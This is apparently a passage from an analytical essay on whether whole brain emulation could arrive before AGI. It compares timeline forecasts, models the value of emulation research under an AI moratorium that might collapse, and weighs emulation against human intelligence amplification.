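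He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, he says, and the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. A 50-year delay would move the human from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. He extrapolates from current equipment prices that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, so his total for the whole project assumes that prices will fall a lot. He also expects the first human model to combine data from many brains, which would make it a generic human brain and not an emulation in the sense used here. The 2026 essay suggests that he may also have in mind a model with fixed synapses, but this is doubtful, since he lists plasticity among the things a viable emulation must include.

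Forecasts for AGI are mostly earlier:

| Forecast | Date | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Schons | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later | A generic human brain model |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | 2047 (median) | Machines better than people at every task |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing power | 2030s | AGI, under varying definitions |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably 2027 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers |

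The two middle AI forecasts come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organization RAND. In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also note that some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. They warn that forecasters often mean different things by AGI and have no track record on this question.

The last forecast is from the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the work. They expect AI that no longer needs human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually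 all tasks before 2028. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave only even odds that AI would stop needing human researchers before 2029.

These forecasts can change substantially within months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an earlier shift, in which one forecaster's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. But the November forecast would have to be about twenty years too early for Schons's generic brain to arrive first, even on his optimistic schedule.

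The survey is the only forecast here under which emulation has a reasonable chance of arriving first. Its median date for AGI is 2047, close to Schons's optimistic date for emulation. But the researchers answered in 2023, and their median was 13 years earlier than the one from a survey the year before. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2047, AI will probably have improved slowly, and Schons's falling costs depend heavily on better AI for tracing neurons. So it isn't safe to combine a late date for AGI with an optimistic date for emulation.

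### Hanson's dissent

Hanson has long thought that emulation might well come first. For years he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialty had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, and that progress had not noticeably accelerated. At that pace, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries, while he thought emulation might be feasible within about a century.

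Hanson asked people about fields they knew well, which is usually better than asking them to guess a date. But the calculation assumes that progress continues at the same pace and that each specialty has to advance separately. Language models have since improved at translation, programming and mathematics at the same time, using much the same methods. A reader of Hanson's blog had objected earlier that computers running vaguely brain-inspired code were already everywhere, while emulations of adult brains didn't exist, so the brain-inspired code would probably stay ahead, and so far it has. Hanson's view that emulations would come first would become plausible again if AI progress stalled for decades while neuroscience and computer hardware kept improving.

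### A moonshot by 2040

Sandberg helped organize the Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop on speeding up emulation. One speaker was Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2011, when that institute was called the Singularity Institute, its own workshop had advised against accelerating emulation.

The plan davidad presented there assumes unlimited funding. Like Schons, he wants to use expansion microscopy and to read many of a neuron's molecules as well as its connections, so that software can infer how the neuron behaves without anyone having recorded it in a living brain.

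In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad, Sandberg and Thiergart discuss possible obstacles to the plan. One is barcoding, in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins so that software can recognize scattered pieces of the same cell. E11 Bio, a research nonprofit, has developed such barcodes for mice. But neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so someone would need to deliver the genes throughout a living person's brain. Brighter X-ray sources might make barcoding unnecessary by imaging larger pieces of tissue, but researchers have so far resolved synapses with X-rays only in tiny samples.

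Another obstacle is that nobody has taken even a small brain through every stage, from preserved tissue to a working emulation. If the final model behaved wrongly, the mistake might be in the preservation, the labels, the tracing or the neuron models, and the team might have to repeat the whole process to find it. Schons estimates that the first accurate emulation of a fly or fish will come between 2029 and 2034. That would leave six to eleven years for the mouse and human emulations in Davidad's plan.

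*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts annual funding for emulation research in the low tens of millions of dollars, so a $1 billion grant would be 10 to 50 times the yearly total. That money would have a limited effect at first, because the field has only a few hundred researchers and laboratories would need years to hire and train enough people to use it well. The essay predicts basically no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. It says that spending on the scale of AI, hundreds of billions of dollars a year, could bring emulation forward substantially, but that nobody is likely to spend so much before AGI.

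Even if davidad's plan worked exactly on time, 2040 would be later than every AGI forecast in the table except the 2023 survey.

### If AGI comes first

Advanced AI could itself speed up emulation. It could trace and proofread neurons almost for free, choose better experiments and write faster simulations. Schons doubts that these gains would multiply across the whole project, because it has dozens of steps that must happen in order and many of them involve handling tissue. The 2026 essay estimates how long the physical steps would take even with superintelligent AI in charge:

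| Step | Time | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Work out how neurons respond and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature, and the work needs at least two batches |
| Scan, emulate and test a mouse | 2–4 months | Any mistake means another round of weeks or months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Preparing the tissue takes several weeks, however many machines are available |

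The total is 7 to 20 months. The essay's own estimate is roughly six months at the very optimistic end, and more realistically over a year.

The shorter totals assume about $10 billion of equipment and many microscopes. A three-month scan would need around 64,000 of them, but factories worldwide now make only a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind each year. The essay predicts that manufacturers will expand quickly because the instruments are fairly simple, and assumes they can do so during the earlier steps. Late deliveries of cameras or lasers would also delay the scan.

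The table also leaves out tests on monkeys, which a careful team would probably want, and long tests of the finished emulation. Testing whether a copy's values stayed the same over a year of its own experience would take a year at human speed, or about ten weeks at five times that speed, which is roughly the limit on current hardware. A shorter test could miss the slow drift in values that faulty plasticity rules might cause.

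AI might instead find a way around all this, perhaps by inventing a scanner that works on living brains. The essay argues that this is unlikely because the scanner would have to get several petabytes of data through the skull without damaging the tissue, and no known method comes close. This is the most speculative part of the estimate because it depends on guessing what an AI much cleverer than the author could invent.

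Preparing now would save very little of that time. According to the essay, spending $100 million before AGI would make emulation arrive only six to nine days sooner after AGI, because AI would quickly redo or surpass most of the work. If AI kept improving during the remaining year or more, the first emulated person would exist alongside AI systems far more capable than the ones that had built her. She could help make the transition safer only if people had held back AI development while waiting for her.

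## Would a halt to AI development change the answer?

A moratorium, meaning an enforced halt to the development of more capable AI, would remove the two main obstacles to promoting emulation. De novo AI would stop advancing, so an emulation could still arrive before AI far beyond human ability. The research would also have a use, because the world would need a safe way to resume AI development, and trustworthy emulated researchers might provide one. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* treats this as the most favorable case for investing in emulation. Its author can't see how emulations would matter without a moratorium.

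A halt to AI development matters most for the boldest proposed use of an emulation, gradually making one emulated person more intelligent until she is a superintelligence with human values. This work would be slow and risky. Without a halt, every AI company would have to choose not to improve its own systems in the meantime, even though those systems would already be more capable than the emulation and easier to improve.

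In the 2026 discussion of whether emulation research does net harm, one supporter called emulation the safest thing to fund once governments have banned AGI research. The supporter gives emulation less than a 5 percent chance of competing with AI companies in a free market, partly because nobody can mass-produce the scanners and an emulated mouse would earn too little to attract investors. Under a ban, an emulation project wouldn't have to compete, so it would have time for animal tests, which the supporter thinks make its progress easier to check than progress in AI alignment.

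A halt would also leave time to watch a finished copy for slow changes in its values. That could take a year or more, and a team racing an AI company would be tempted to skip it.

### Banning research that needs only a laptop

The critic who opposes emulation research replied that such research is itself AGI research, because it would produce partial brain emulations long before it could copy a person. A government that banned AGI research but funded emulation would be paying for some of the knowledge it had tried to suppress.

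That knowledge is also the hardest kind to restrict with a ban. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay on raising human intelligence, distinguishes "Red" AI research, which scales up proven methods in large training runs, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ideas. Inspectors can find a large data center by its chips, electricity use and heat. Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, so it is hard to detect or even define. Red research is more likely to produce AGI soon, but Blue research does more to bring it closer in the long run, which matters because a moratorium might have to last a long time.

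Emulation involves both kinds of activity. Working out how a synapse changes over several hours is Blue research, and anyone who read the results could try them on a small network at home. Running a finished emulation takes tens of thousands of AI chips, the kind of cluster inspectors would look for. A moratorium would therefore have to exempt emulation data centers, and its inspectors would have to be able to tell whether the chips held a faithful copy of a person's brain or an enlarged piece of its cortex trained to write software.

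A law banning AGI could also cover whole brain emulations, depending on its wording. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* suggests that a policy might replace the term "AGI" with "computer programs that learn, perform tasks, or answer questions in full generality", and a faithful emulation would do all of those things. The author had asked five to ten people the title's question, including some who knew something about policy, and none had thought about it before.

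The critic hopes that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could together delay AGI considerably, though not forever. People would still think about AI, but they might be afraid to share their findings. Byrnes considers this extraordinarily unlikely. He points out that it is still legal everywhere to do basic research that might make uranium enrichment cheap or let someone make a super-plague in a garage. When the United States tried to restrict exports of an algorithm, he says, the attempt failed in practice and then in court. He also expects people developing new kinds of AI to present their work as the safe alternative to language models, usually in good faith. An exemption for emulation would give them an even better cover, since safety advocates themselves would have asked for it.

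Governments strong enough to stop AI companies could perhaps license a single emulation project and control what its staff published. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* considers a stricter project that avoids learning anything general about the brain and, if it can't copy a whole brain, disbands without sharing its discoveries. The paper predicts that such a project would fail, because practical plans for emulation save effort by modeling parts of the brain.

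### Does the leak matter either way?

Supporters of whole brain emulation can argue that leaks from emulation research matter little, whether or not governments ban AI research. Without a ban, companies will build superintelligence whatever emulation researchers publish, and under a ban nobody will be able to use what leaks.

In late 2026, it is mostly true that AI companies have little use for findings that leak from emulation research. But an emulation would also arrive too late to help, so this is a reason to ignore the research rather than fund it. If de novo AI stalled, there would be time for an emulation, but the leaked findings would also become more useful to AI companies.

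The second half assumes the ban works perfectly and never ends. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to a tenth of the computing power that AGI would need with known methods. If someone discovered a learning rule in an emulated mouse that made training ten times as efficient, a legal training run would be enough to produce AGI. If the treaty collapsed, AI development would resume with everything researchers had learned in the meantime.

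The reply does hold for a permanent ban that also covers small experiments. But a ban that effective would already have dealt with the danger, so the world would need emulations much less.

### Racing against collapse

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates the value of emulation research under a moratorium that might not last. In its model, AI can already do most of the intellectual work when the moratorium begins, so building an emulation takes only *T* = 12 months. The moratorium collapses at a constant monthly rate *h*. If it is very stable, emulation arrives in time even without earlier research, and if it is very unstable, it collapses before anyone can finish. Earlier research makes a difference only if the collapse falls in the short period between when emulation would be finished with that research and when it would be finished without it.

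The chance that the moratorium lasts *t* months is e^(−*ht*). If research makes emulation arrive *D* months sooner, the chance that this makes the difference is

e^(−*h*(*T* − *D*)) − e^(−*hT*) ≈ *hD* × e^(−*hT*)

Here *hD* is roughly the chance of a collapse during any given period of *D* months, and e^(−*hT*) is the chance that the moratorium has survived until then. Differentiating their product with respect to *h* gives *D* × e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *hT*), which is zero when *h* = 1/*T*. The product then reaches its maximum, *D*/(e*T*), so the research is worth most when the moratorium lasts, on average, as long as the emulation takes to build.

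For a $100 million grant, the essay takes *D* to be 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, for example, it expects about $600 million of other spending on emulation before then. All that research would save only about two months, because advanced AI would redo most of it. The grant would pay for about 15 percent of the total, and 15 percent of two months is 0.3. The result is about the same if AGI is five years away, but only 0.1 months if it is twenty years away. With *D* = 0.3, the maximum is

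0.3 / (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9 percent

| Average life of the moratorium | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Chance that arriving 0.3 months sooner makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4% |
| 30 years | 97% | 0.1% |

The essay lowers the figure to 0.3 percent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. That corresponds to a moratorium lasting either a little under four months or a little over seven years on average.

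The essay then allows for the chance that the situation never arises. It gives a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful for safety in principle, and a 10 percent chance that countries agree on a moratorium if so, which makes 1 percent for both. In that case, it supposes that having emulations before the collapse would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, or 1,000 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. The grant's benefit is therefore

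0.003 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.03 basis points

That is 0.3 basis points per billion dollars. Smaller grants look better because the time saved grows more slowly than the money spent. The essay estimates that $10 million would save 0.15 months, or 1.5 basis points per billion, while $1 billion would save only half a month, or 0.05 basis points per billion. It concludes that $10 million might be worth spending, but that a $1 billion grant would fall well below the standard a funder should set.

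### What the estimate depends on

The collapse rate matters less than one might expect, since even the ideal rate only triples the result. The time saved and the chance of a moratorium could be wrong by much more. In this table everything else stays at the essay's values:

| Months saved by $100 million | Chance of a moratorium | Basis points per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.3 |
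| 3 | 10% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 15 |

A project might save three months by finishing one batch of plasticity experiments in advance. But the results would have to be good enough that nobody wanted to repeat the experiments with the help of better AI, and according to the essay, they probably wouldn't be.

The model also assumes that the halt comes late. If countries stopped AI development before AI could do most of the work on emulation, emulation might take 20 years. If a $100 million grant shortened that by a year, which is a generous assumption, the best case would be 12 / (2.718 × 240), or 1.8 percent. That is only twice the original figure, and it would require a moratorium that lasted 20 years on average.

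The essay leaves any harm out of the calculation because it considers the acceleration of AI negligible. But the benefit is tiny too. By the essay's own central estimate, the same $100 million brings AI forward by 0.8 days. If an extra year of preparation is worth one percentage point of safety, the value used earlier in weighing a push for emulation, the loss is

(0.8 / 365) × 100 ≈ 0.22 basis points

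The loss is about seven times the benefit. The grant would break even if a year of preparation were worth only about a seventh of a percentage point. With the values in the table's last row, however, the benefit would be 1.5 basis points, easily more than the loss.

The model also leaves out the critic's main worry, which is that the research could make the moratorium more fragile. The chance of having emulations in time is e^(−*hT*), so shortening *T* by 2.5 percent (0.3 months out of 12) does no good if *h*, the monthly collapse rate, rises by slightly more than 2.5 percent. For a moratorium that lasts a year on average, that means a rise from 8.3 to about 8.5 percent. A single published learning rule could plausibly cause that increase, and nobody could measure so small a change. Emulation research could also make a moratorium last longer, because governments might be more patient if they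 could see what they were waiting for.

### Making people cleverer instead

The critic would rather use a moratorium to raise human intelligence by biological means. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Yudkowsky also sees human intelligence amplification, or HIA, as a main way out once people have delayed AGI for a while. He hopes that much cleverer people could solve alignment. The essay's author works on HIA and partly defers to Yudkowsky, so their opinions aren't independent.

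*Why would making humans smarter help?*, on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's website If Anyone Builds It, describes people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalizing, and might no longer expect an idea to work when it wouldn't. That would be especially valuable if humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence.

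*Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of having many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody alive has. *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* says the best way to get there is probably reprogenetics, which means engineering the genes that future children inherit.

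Reprogenetics has an important advantage over emulation. Half-finished work on it may produce some healthier or slightly cleverer children, whereas half-finished emulation research may give AI developers a learning algorithm. The children would also have living human brains, so engineers wouldn't have to write plasticity rules for them. Brain implants are less clearly safe, because developing them might require better access to the brain. The critic would accept that risk if implants could make people much more intelligent, but doesn't see how they would.

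The main disadvantage is time. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post that recommends funding HIA, objects that an enhanced person born today wouldn't be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. The post makes a pause in AI the top priority but argues that people would still need a way out of the danger eventually. It says that having one in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce existential risk by about a percentage point, even if AGI is more likely than not within 15 years.

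A constant-rate model like the one above gives a rough check. If the median date for AGI is 15 years away, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is about 16 percent after 40 years and 10 percent after 50. The ten years saved therefore matter in about 6 percent of cases. To reduce the risk by a percentage point, enhanced people would have to prevent a catastrophe in one of every six of those cases, which is believable. But if the median is two years away, as the shortest forecasts suggest, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived after 40 years is about one in a million, and HIA would depend on a moratorium even more than emulation does.

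Whether emulation or enhancement is the better choice depends on when the halt starts and how long it lasts. If AI can already help build an emulation in about a year, a halt with an average life of five years has an 82 percent chance of lasting long enough to finish it. The halt has less than a 1 percent chance of lasting the 25 years that an enhanced child needs to grow up and become a researcher, and AI can't do much to speed that up. If the halt starts earlier, both approaches take decades and enhancement may well be faster. According to a reply in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2*, implants or signaling molecules could in theory be much quicker than reprogenetics.

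The supporter who wants to fund emulation under a ban also prefers it to HIA because the feedback is quicker. Researchers would wait years to give enhanced children their first tests, and longer to learn about late effects. The supporter thinks even enhanced researchers should probably build a faithful emulation before attempting AGI, because ordinary people couldn't judge whether the enhanced researchers' AGI was safe.

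### Would cleverer people just build AGI sooner?

Enhanced people could work on AI as well as on its safety. *HIA and X-risk part 2* collects the reasons to worry about this, although its author supports enhancement. Extra intelligence speeds up a field most when its main obstacle is hard ideas, which describes Blue research well. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger and waiting for politicians to act, and most people alive today would get little or no enhancement. AI researchers might therefore get so far ahead of regulators that rules no longer restrained them. Byrnes similarly expects enhanced people to do better research on both alignment and AI capabilities, leaving the overall situation much the same.

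*HIA and X-risk part 1* answers with a reversal test. It argues that making humanity less intelligent wouldn't reduce the risk and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best possible, so raising it would probably help. The first claim is doubtful because less intelligent people would probably take longer to build AGI. For the argument to work, their worse judgment would have to increase the risk more than the extra time reduced it.

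A better answer is that alignment may have to work the first time, so people must understand the problem in advance, while AI developers can learn from each failed attempt to build AGI and so need less foresight. Enhanced people might also see the danger more easily, and if nearly all of them opposed AGI, other researchers would find it harder to keep working on it. Part 1 also suggests that people would have less reason to gamble on AGI if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases. That would lower *h* in the collapse model.

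*HIA and X-risk part 2* replies that alignment might still lose. There is far more Blue research than alignment research, and building a safe AI powerful enough to end the danger would probably require advances that also help careless developers. A moratorium would prevent large AI companies from using money and status to attract enhanced people, but it couldn't stop those people from thinking about algorithms at home.

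Emulation has an advantage over enhancement here, because whoever ran the project could choose whom to copy, and at $40,000 an hour there would be few copies to supervise. The essay on HIA's risks assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it seems largely infeasible and ethically fraught. In that case, nobody could reserve it for people who intended to work on safety.
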